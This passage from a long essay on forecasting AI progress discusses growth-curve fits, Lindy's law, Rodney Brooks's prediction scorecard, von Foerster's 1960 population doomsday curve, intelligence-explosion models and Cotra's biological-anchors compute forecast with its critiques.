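where y is performance, α and β set the starting level and speed, and λ sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic. In all six series λ was negative by a statistically significant amount, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the simple exponential.

This supports the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart, on which his 2045 date partly depends. But they couldn't establish what kind of bend it was. They also tried Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve that switches once from one ordinary exponential to another. On a score that penalises extra parameters, the two-piece curve beat the hyperbolic one in five of the six series, and the double exponential lost to it in four. The differences were too small to choose between the curves.

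The choice of curve matters for a forecast. On the two-piece curve, progress sped up once, perhaps around the Second World War, and has had a constant doubling time since. Kurzweil's curve keeps accelerating, and the hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Nagy and colleagues found such dates too uncertain to be useful. None of their curves has a ceiling, so the test doesn't show whether Modis is right about the future.

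A later study by several of the same researchers compared a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Erin Baker, an engineering professor not involved in the study, told MIT News that both fit past data equally well, a result she called "surprising and useful". The two laws give the same curve if production grows exponentially, but they diverge when buyers lose interest, as iPod buyers did. If Wright's law is right, a halt in AI spending would also slow the fall in chip prices, and computation would grow even more slowly than in the example above.

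### Calling the end is also a forecast

Past data can't show where a ceiling is, so a sceptic who says a trend is about to flatten needs evidence as much as someone who extrapolates it does. Scott Alexander makes this argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten, citing several cases in which experts predicted a flattening too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to slow, but it continued at the same rate. He also cites a recent S-curve for AI capabilities that the next models soon exceeded.

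These cases are no more representative than Modis's, because Alexander chose trends that continued after forecasters expected them to level off, just as Modis chose several that flattened. Alexander also gives a counterexample, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engines and has stood at about 3,500 km/h since. The best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what drives it. Alexander thinks a good engineer could have predicted the airspeed limit from the physics of the engine, and a good economist could have seen that no country would pay for the next generation.

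For a trend that nobody understands, he suggests Lindy's law, which assumes that it will last about as long again as it already has. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted T years will end within the next t years with a probability of

t / (T + t)

Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026. Its chance of ending within two years is then 2/9, or 22%. By the same formula, it has about a 70% chance of lasting until the end of 2029 and a 27% chance of lasting until 2045. These are the probabilities that the trend continues, not that it will have produced human-level AI by those dates.

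The rule would have helped Brooks in 2004. It gives his iPod trend, then one year old, about a 5% chance of lasting another 20 years, and the genome trend, then 14 years old, nearly an even chance of lasting until 2020.

But the answer depends heavily on the trend's assumed start date. If Brooks had treated the iPod as part of the exponential fall in hard-disk storage prices that began in about 1981, Lindy's law would have given his forecast a 53% chance instead of 5%. Kurzweil could likewise date his computing trend from 1900 and claim an 87% chance that it lasts until 2045. Lindy's law is a reasonable guard against treating a one-year trend as permanent, but it gives forecasters no basis for choosing which trend to count.

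### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks was more cautious in his 2018 predictions. In his January 2026 scorecard, he recalls that he almost predicted when the price of Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew nothing about how people price it. Storage and DNA had also been outside his field. By 2018 he had worked in AI and robotics for 42 years, and he based his estimates on how long ideas in those fields usually take to spread.

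Brooks predicted that a "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers had already published the key paper. Large language models fit this description well. They became widely known around 2023, and the paper that introduced their underlying design had appeared in June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the date. His experience helped him estimate the speed of progress, but he says he had no idea that the next big thing would be language models.

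In mid-2026, Brooks changed the format of his scorecard. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the three long tables, graded seven predictions before their dates and left 19 open, none due before 2030. His January reviews will mention each open prediction when its date comes and will also discuss five newer predictions about the decade up to 2036. The newer predictions mostly describe a direction, for example that the dexterity of humanoid robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands", and are harder to grade than predictions with dates.

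Six of the seven predictions Brooks graded early say that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so they come true even if it never happens. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of American car sales before 2027, and in 2025 they made up less than 8.5%. He was right, but that figure is equally consistent with a prediction of "no earlier than 2035". The seventh prediction was that regular suborbital tourist flights would begin by 2026, and he marked it as too optimistic.

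Brooks also has to interpret his own wording, as Kurzweil did. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Passengers in San Francisco can already order such a ride from Waymo, owned by Google's parent company. Brooks doesn't count it because people at Waymo can step in remotely when a car is confused. He has a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like this. The distinction is fair, since the industry had promised cars that needed no such help, but a stricter grader could mark the prediction wrong.

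Brooks also predicted that 50 large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028. He made this prediction easier to disprove by relaxing his rule to count services with remote operators. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and Brooks doesn't see how it could then grow fivefold in a single year. He assumes that growth won't suddenly speed up, which is itself a cautious extrapolation. If the number of cities kept doubling every year, Waymo would serve 40 in 2028 and pass 50 in 2029.

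## Von Foerster's 13 November 2026 and models of accelerating growth

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. Unlike the curves that Kurzweil and Brooks extended, theirs reached infinity on a definite date, Friday, 13 November 2026, which they put in the title of their article in *Science*. That day has passed. According to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*, about 8.3 billion people were alive shortly before it.

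Researchers still use the equation behind the curve, with software in place of people, to model an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves AI faster and faster.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

Von Foerster's argument began with a difference between people and other animals. As most species become more crowded, their members compete for food and growth slows, which produces an S-curve. People can talk to each other and cooperate. He therefore thought that a larger population would be better at feeding and protecting its members, so that its growth rate would rise with its size. If the growth rate is proportional to the population N, then

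dN/dt = aN²

Dividing both sides by N² shows that the reciprocal, 1/N, falls by the same amount, a, every year. It therefore reaches zero on a definite date, when N becomes infinite. For a population that starts at N₀, this takes 1/(aN₀) years. Since aN₀ is the growth rate at the start, a population that begins by growing 2% a year becomes infinite after 50 years, whereas exponential growth at 2% would less than triple it in that time.

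Growth doesn't have to be proportional to the exact square of the population for the population to become infinite in a finite time. If dN/dt = aN^(1+ε), this happens after 1/(ε × initial growth rate) years for any ε above zero. Growth is exponential when ε is zero and slower when ε is below zero.

Von Foerster and his students collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and let the data choose the exponent. Their best fit was

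N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

which makes ε almost exactly 1. The typical gap between formula and estimate was about 7%, and they gave the date an error of 5.5 years either way. The choice of a Friday the 13th was a flourish. The figure 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its last decimal place is worth nearly four days.

They also calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins hold only if the formula is right. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, an online discussion of the model, a curve that reaches infinity around 2100 and has a slightly larger exponent also fits reasonably well. Extended backwards, the original formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

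### How population left the curve

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 (1 January) | 205 | 8.3 |

For three decades the forecast was close, with population slightly ahead of it. Stuart Umpleby titled a 1987 article in Science "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) dates the departure from the curve to around 1993, halfway to the predicted day. But Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says population was still ahead in 1994, and *End of the world in 2026?* dates the departure to around 2000.

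The growth rate departed from the formula before the total did. Under the formula, the rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it should have risen from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and was below 2% in 1990. Population stayed close to the curve for so long only because it had earlier been above it.

Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, attributes the population boom to medicine, hygiene and better food supplies, which kept more children alive, rather than to people choosing to have more children. As fewer children died, families had fewer children, especially once contraception spread and people moved to cities. The United Nations now expects world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

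The feedback in the model failed because, beyond a certain point, people who were better off had smaller families. *End of the world in 2026?* attributes the failure to the model's lack of any limit on resources. That explanation fits the history poorly, because birth rates fell early in rich countries, where food was plentiful.

Von Foerster and his students wrote that doomsday would come only if population kept growing as it had for two millennia. Their remedy was to halve the birth rate, which according to IBTimes UK is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. They argued at length that technology would continue to feed everyone, but they gave no comparable reason to expect birth rates to stay high, so on that point their forecast was exponentialism applied to a curve steeper than an exponential.

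### A date needs feedback or a threshold

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argues in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that the AI Singularity can't be a literal singularity. That would require the doubling time of machine intelligence to shrink to zero, and he knows of no theoretical basis for expecting this. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that many Singularity believers claim only exponential growth, which doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

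Felten went too far when he added that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that population once grew by 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1% and then 1%. Faster-than-exponential growth can evidently last for millennia. Christiano conceded that it can't last forever, and thought the question was whether there is still room for growth of 10% or 100% a year.

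The writer Kevin Kelly objects in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that an exponential curve seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge wherever the chart ends. This is because half of the quantity has always appeared within the last doubling time. Someone who drew the chart in 1800 would have seen a Singularity about to happen.

Kelly also used a chart from Kurzweil's 2005 book that shows major events in evolution and technology getting closer together. Both its axes are logarithmic, and its line stops about 30 years before the present. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005) and concluded that the Singularity should be "right on our doorstep", not forty years away.

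Kurzweil replied, correctly, that it isn't valid to extend a line on such a chart. The time axis counts backwards from the present, so any line that continues far enough reaches the present, whatever the data. Von Foerster's chart also had two logarithmic axes, but it counted backwards from a date he had estimated. His points form a straight line only if that date is about right, so his chart did test the estimate.

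Kurzweil gave his event-horizon answer to Kelly's more general objection and added that exponential growth, though it looks the same everywhere, becomes explosive once it reaches "transformative levels". When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled from 10,000 connected computers to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists noticed. Ten years later the network doubled from 10 million to 20 million, and the consequences were far greater.

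This is a good answer to Kelly, but it means that a forecaster can't get a date from the curve alone. Kurzweil has to say which level is transformative, and his date of 2045 depends on his choice of a billion times human brainpower. A forecaster who doesn't want to choose a level needs growth that accelerates towards a fixed date, and a reason to expect such growth.

### From more people to more software

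In *1960*, Scott Alexander (2019) attributes von Foerster's curve to a feedback loop in which more people produced more technology, which supported more people. The loop broke when population growth slowed in the 1960s. He suggests that AI could restart it by turning money into researchers. In the opening note read on SSC Podcast (2019), he calls the post "very speculative" and credits Christiano with most of its good ideas.

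David Roodman, an economist then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, applied the same kind of growth law to world economic output in 2020, using estimates that go back to 10,000 BC. His model includes random shocks, so it gives a range of dates when output could become infinite, with a median of 2047. He didn't take the infinity literally. The median is close to Kurzweil's 2045, but the two dates refer to different events. Growth in world output hasn't accelerated since the 1960s.

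Some models apply the feedback to AI itself rather than to population or output. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), Kendiukhov measures AI by processor speed and assumes that human engineers double it every 18 months. If people start out a hundred times ahead, AI catches up in ten years. AI then takes over the engineering, its growth becomes proportional to the square of its speed, and the speed becomes infinite 2.2 years later. Counted from 2020, that would be around 2032, although Kendiukhov says the numbers are only an illustration.

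The length of the last step depends on how strongly the growth rate responds to the engineer's intelligence (ε). If growth speeds up smoothly from its rate at the handover, ε = 1 gives the 2.2 years, ε = 0.39 gives 5.5 years and ε = 0.1 gives about 22. With ε = 0, the model never reaches infinity. Kendiukhov admits that we can't determine the right value from past growth. Human intelligence stays constant before the handover, so every version of the model produces the same exponential curve up to that point.

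In September 2026, Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a working paper on what might happen if AI took over AI research. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, describe the equation at its core:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the effective amount of research labour. The constant β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. Once AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and ε equals λ − β. The paper's central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so ε is 0.39.

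With these numbers, each doubling of software quality makes new ideas harder to find, which by itself would halve the growth rate. But it also doubles the research labour, which by itself would make growth about 2.6 times as fast. Together, these effects make growth about 1.3 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings, or a 500-fold improvement, take about 17 months, and infinitely many would take 19.

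Chan and colleagues regard the infinity as the point where their model breaks down, and they expect physical limits to stop the acceleration eventually. The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research, so predicting a calendar date requires a separate forecast of when that will happen.

### A range of dates and little warning

Li and colleagues replace the smooth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random. Each one multiplies the software's quality, so the next is likely to come sooner. They calculate how the date when growth becomes infinite varies, and how early an observer could distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth. Times in the table are in months, and the other inputs come from Chan and colleagues.

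| Size of each improvement | Average wait for the infinity | 90% range | Improvements needed to detect it | Average time left by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 |

If progress comes in many small steps, their random delays average out, so the date is fairly predictable and the observer has months of warning. If it comes in a few big jumps, the date could fall almost anywhere within several years, and the observer recognises the explosion only when it is nearly over.

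The observer in this test has unrealistic advantages. They know the initial rate of progress and exactly how much each improvement would speed it up in an explosion, and they see every improvement as it arrives. They decide once, with a 5% chance of error either way. For small steps, the number of improvements they need is about

n ≈ 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the amount that each improvement adds to the logarithm of the arrival rate. The first few improvements carry almost no information, because the two kinds of growth begin at the same speed.

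Waiting also doesn't make the forecast more precise relative to the time left. If each improvement doubles the quality of the software, the standard deviation of the remaining wait is always 37% of its average. Li and colleagues calculate that, to have a 95% chance of being ready, a response that takes a year must start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The explosion Chan and colleagues describe begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so the response would have to start before AI had taken over the research.

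All these figures assume an explosion, which requires λ to be larger than β. One estimate that Chan and colleagues cite gives a 90% range of 0.73 to 2.09 for the ratio λ/β. Li and colleagues fit a distribution to this range and get a 74% chance of an explosion. If one happens, the median wait in the smooth model is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years. The average wait is infinite, because ratios just above 1 give extremely long waits.

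Li and colleagues show that the infinity disappears if every improvement takes some fixed time, however short, to start helping with research. Growth can still be enormous. With a three-month delay and the central estimates, the total number of doublings so far eventually doubles about every six months. A forecaster who allows for such delays has to choose a threshold, as Kurzweil did.

Li and colleagues state that none of their numbers is a forecast of AI development. They leave out limits on computing power and data, and they have no measurement of how large a typical improvement is.

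### Whether the feedback is strong enough

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion lack support. He cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad says that claims this extraordinary need correspondingly strong evidence, and that showing such growth is physically possible isn't enough.

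He expects research to get harder as the easiest discoveries are used up. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry kept up Moore's law only by spending far more on research.

Unlike the drug figures, the chip figures are encouraging. At one doubling every two years, chips improved about three-million-fold over that period, while research effort grew roughly 18-fold. Each doubling therefore took only 14% more research effort than the last. If each doubling of AI quality doubled the research effort, as Chan and colleagues assume for fully automated research, ideas getting harder to find at this pace wouldn't prevent an explosion.

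Felten makes a similar argument from chess in a second post for Princeton CITP. He notes that chess programs' ratings rose in a straight line for over 30 years while their computing power grew exponentially. If designing better machines is like this, he argues, their intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly. However, the rating scale is logarithmic. Every additional 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same programs improved exponentially when measured in odds. Walsh warns that any claim about exponential growth in intelligence likewise depends on the scale used.

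Walsh gives an example of diminishing returns that doesn't depend on exponential inputs. If a system's first improvement to itself adds half its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its intelligence will never more than double, even after infinitely many improvements. In 2016, he still expected AI to surpass people within 30 or 40 years.

In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reply to the argument from diminishing returns. In their economic model, research in one sector also makes research in others more productive. Automation strengthens these links and offsets the diminishing returns, so growth can become faster than exponential under conditions they specify.

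Thorstad argues more convincingly that the acceleration has to last while intelligence grows by many orders of magnitude. He calls expecting such sustained acceleration from population a "Malthusian mistake". Von Foerster's curve was based on two thousand years of data, but the feedback still failed within a few years of publication because of a change in family size that the formula left out. An intelligence explosion has no comparable record, and a shortage of chips or slow experiments could interrupt it.

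In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that the present feedback from AI to AI research is too weak to sustain itself. That counts against the claim that an explosion has already begun, but it doesn't refute Chan and colleagues' model, which starts when AI does all the research. People still direct the work today. In August, OpenAI recorded 3.1 workdays of coding-agent running time for every human workday, but Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't measure how much effective research labour the agents add. To estimate ε before research is fully automated, researchers would need to measure how much progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, and separate that from the effect of larger computing budgets.

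## Cotra's biological anchors: a compute forecast stated as probabilities

Chan and colleagues' model requires a separate forecast of its starting date. In the early 2020s, many people looking for a date for advanced AI relied on Ajeya Cotra's draft report, written at Open Philanthropy. Like Moravec and Kurzweil, she compared computers with the brain. She estimated the computation needed to train a mind as well as to run one, and she gave a probability for every year instead of a single date.

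In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model. According to Epoch AI's summary, *Grokking bioanchors*, this means a model that, if people ran many copies of it, would change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a model needn't resemble a human mind, so her dates aren't directly comparable with Kurzweil's 2029.

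### Six estimates of the training computation

For most of her estimates, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in a second. P is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and K × P^α is the number of training examples that a model with P parameters needs. H is the horizon length, roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

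She set F at about 10¹⁶, ten times her central estimate for the brain, and P at about 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) puts her median training set at 22 trillion examples. If H is one year, or 3 × 10⁷ seconds, training takes

10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁷ × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP

GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, had taken about 10²³.

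The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that answers customer calls can learn mostly from whether its next few words make sense. A model that has to learn skills which evolution shaped over generations might need years of experience per example. She considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and each tenfold increase in H makes training ten times as expensive. She therefore split this approach into three "anchors" and added three others:

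| Anchor | What sets the training requirement | Median, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | H from 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | H from 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | H from 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
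| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, which gives 10²⁴ operations. Cotra set the median ten thousand times higher for two reasons. Machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and a threshold near 10²⁴ would have made it quite likely that AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, had already used enough computation to produce an AI that could transform the world.

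For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that each computed, on average, as much as a nematode, a tiny worm.

### What a developer could afford

Cotra's projections start in 2025, with $1 billion for the most expensive training run. This budget doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest economy, a limit she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project. The price of computation halves every two and a half years and levels off after falling by a factor of a million. Better algorithms halve the computation needed for training every two to three years, up to a cap that depends on the anchor.

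Together, these trends increase a developer's effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. The budget reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and growth then slows to about 1.8-fold a year.

The 2050 estimate shows how the model produces a probability. A budget of one percent of American output would be about $500 billion that year. Cotra starts from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020, and halving the price twelve times raises that to 4 × 10²⁰. The budget would therefore buy 2 × 10³² FLOP. Better algorithms multiply its value by about 4,000, making it equivalent to 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. The anchors with medians below that level carry 60% of the weight. Her full calculation, which also includes the spread around each median and the caps on algorithmic improvement, gives a probability of about 47%.

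The same calculation gives about 8% before 2030 and 78% before 2100. The probability reaches 50% in 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

A reader who disagrees with one input can change it and keep the others, which isn't possible with a bare date. Someone who believes data is the bottleneck, for example, can raise the training requirement and enter a trend for data collection. One reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra's post announcing the report, compared the report to a climate model and thought everyone should derive their dates from some version of it. Moravec and Kurzweil had treated it as nearly certain that enough computation would produce the event. Cotra gave an 80% chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 by a large but not astronomical amount would work.

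However, each growth rate was a single value. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, objected that this made the forecast overconfident. His own version of the model gave a median of 2036. The thresholds still came from biology, and their spread, from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, corresponds to about 33 years at 2.5-fold growth a year.

### The revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She put the probability of it arriving at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 (up from 15%) and 60% by 2050.

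Her most important reason was that she now thought a model that could automate most of the work of developing AI would be enough. She had previously pictured one that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. If people needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that did this work ten times as fast would need one year.

Programming also seemed easier to learn from short tasks, which reduced the horizon length. Cotra gave more weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough.

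She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, by a factor of nearly ten. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that correction moves the date by only about two and a half years.

One discovery pushed her toward a later date. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed with a model called Chinchilla that training data should grow in proportion to the number of parameters. Cotra had assumed that data should grow as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8, so a network the size of a brain would need more data and compute to train than she had estimated. A commenter found it strange that learning to train models more efficiently should delay AI. It does so only because Cotra bases the size of the network on the brain. If the goal is a certain level of performance from a network of any size, the same discovery makes the forecast date earlier.

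Another commenter noticed that her new probabilities rise by almost 4 percentage points a year until 2040 and by only 1 a year after that. Cotra answered that spending can't keep growing at the current pace if transformative AI doesn't arrive. This is a good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but not to place it so close to 2040.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about the dangers of AI for two decades, rejected the whole approach. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) is a series of imaginary conversations that begins in 1988, when Moravec predicts "strong AI" for about 2010. (The real Moravec gave that date for a sufficiently powerful supercomputer.) The series ends with Open Philanthropy and Cotra's report.

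Yudkowsky thinks we can predict that human-level AI will arrive eventually, because brains show that the problem is solvable, but that predicting when is much harder. Some people foresaw nuclear weapons, but not that they would arrive in 1945. The amount of computation an AI needs depends on how its designers build it, and he thinks we can learn very little about that amount by counting what brains or worms compute. He also points out that Cotra's proposal would take about ten trillion times the computation of the single brain that earlier forecasters based their dates on.

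Yudkowsky's imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that the report at least gives a soft upper bound, since a better method could only make AI arrive sooner. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who expects better methods should move the median earlier than 2050. Separately, his own view of AI led him to believe that Cotra's dates were too late.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defended the report. In his *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he argued that Yudkowsky mostly attacked assumptions that Cotra explicitly doesn't make, for example that developers will build transformative AI in the way her model describes. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting limits on the date.

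A biological threshold is also more informative when effective computation grows faster. The 33-year spread between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors shrinks to about 13 years if effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year, as it recently has by one estimate. At that rate, even a poor threshold can give a fairly narrow range of dates, if computation is what developers lack.

### Which inputs proved wrong

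That estimate comes from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the assumptions of Cotra and her colleague Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Scott Alexander discusses it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published in February 2026. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective computation, the amount of computing combined with the efficiency of algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but the amount of computing alone grew that fast. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices were fairly close, but they had not accounted for training runs getting longer.

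The main error was in algorithmic progress. The forecast was based on algorithms becoming about 30% more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200%, a tripling. Cotra had warned that of the four main parts of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Before the results were in, the blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that she spent her time on the wrong things.

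Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained leading image classifiers released from 2012 to 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the best program of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. Cotra also used Paul Christiano's summary of a 2013 study by Katja Grace, which covered six fields. She assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a transformative model that nobody has built. A commenter on the 2022 update reported an estimate of faster progress from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI.

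| Estimate | Time to halve the computation needed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grace, six fields | 13 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.9-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 16 months | 1.7-fold |
| Cotra's assumption | 24 to 36 months | 1.3- to 1.4-fold |
| Sevilla, as reported in 2022 | 12 months | 2-fold |
| Epoch AI's figure in Crox's report card | about 8 months | 3-fold |

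Cotra's estimate would have been well below the latest figure even without her adjustment. Alexander explains that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching AlexNet had become easy, so researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. But we can't infer from a tripling at the frontier how quickly the compute needed to train a transformative model is falling, so Cotra's original doubt still applies.

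The forecast date depends heavily on how fast training compute grows. The middle of Cotra's weighted anchors lies around 10³⁵ FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute. Starting in 2020, a developer would cross that gap in 30 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, in 22 years at 3.6-fold and in 12 years at 10.7-fold. The date moves from 2050 to 2032 with the same threshold. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, he got 2030.

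Alexander notes that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but agreement with current opinion does not test the model. The fastest growth rate also cannot continue for long once budgets stop rising.

*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) is much more critical, though it accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work. If five guesses are each off by a factor of two in random directions, their product is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this requires every guess to be roughly right, and the post takes the nematodes as a sign that Cotra's were not. Alexander had anticipated this objection, arguing that her highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so removing them barely changes the result. That makes the median less sensitive to those extremes but gives no independent reason to trust the middle anchors.

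They also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new methods have arrived. Alexander thinks progress has mostly come from scaling, as Cotra expected. The reply points to test-time compute, which lets a model work longer on each question. It estimates that GPT-5 took only two to three times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter answered that test-time compute soon becomes expensive and can't replace the gains from larger training runs. Cotra's model doesn't account for test-time compute separately, so a forecaster who tracks only training computation would miss part of the recent progress.

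It is too early to conclude, as the post does, that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky was right, because transformative AI has not arrived and her median is still decades away. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, a date to which she gave a probability of about 10%, that would count against her forecast without refuting it.

### Compute models without biological anchors

Later forecasters kept Cotra's framework but looked for other thresholds. *Timelines to Transformative AI* groups her model with Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach because both assume that larger training runs will keep producing more capable systems.

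The Direct Approach starts from measurements of how a language model's prediction error falls as training computation grows. The smaller the error, the more text a judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. In the ideal case, halving the part of the error that better training can remove doubles the text needed. A forecaster chooses a length, such as that of a scientific paper, and calculates how much computation would make the model indistinguishable from a person over that length. This method's anchor is something researchers can measure, rather than the brain, but the forecaster still has to decide what length is enough and extend the measured curve far beyond the largest models.

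Davidson's 2023 takeoff model lets users set the training requirement. Its main addition is a feedback effect in which AI speeds up progress towards the threshold by doing part of the research on chips and algorithms before it can do all of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

Forecasters can disagree widely even when their compute thresholds are close. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* (2023), one participant estimated that transformative AI would require about 10³² FLOP and put the chance of it arriving before 2030 at 2%. Another pointed out that an aggressive version of Davidson's model, with a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, gives 28%. The tenfold difference in the threshold can't explain most of that gap, although the two forecasts also define the event differently.

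### Erdil's argument from task difficulty

All these models extrapolate computation rather than what AI systems can do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extrapolating abilities works only for tasks AI systems already do reasonably well. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation, so anyone who extrapolated from it would have missed the most important AI abilities of 2025.

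Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, recommends estimating the difficulty of tasks that AI can't yet do from what the brain needs to do them. Around 2023, leading training runs passed the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs by age 30, and developers have as much data for most tasks as a person sees in a lifetime. Since AI still fell short of people, he concludes that it lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

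Evolution found one with at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP of useful computation, a limit Erdil takes from thermodynamics. Developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP in total by early 2025, and he expects that total to grow a thousandfold by 2030. If the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to lie in any order of magnitude between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the chance of finding it by then is

3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

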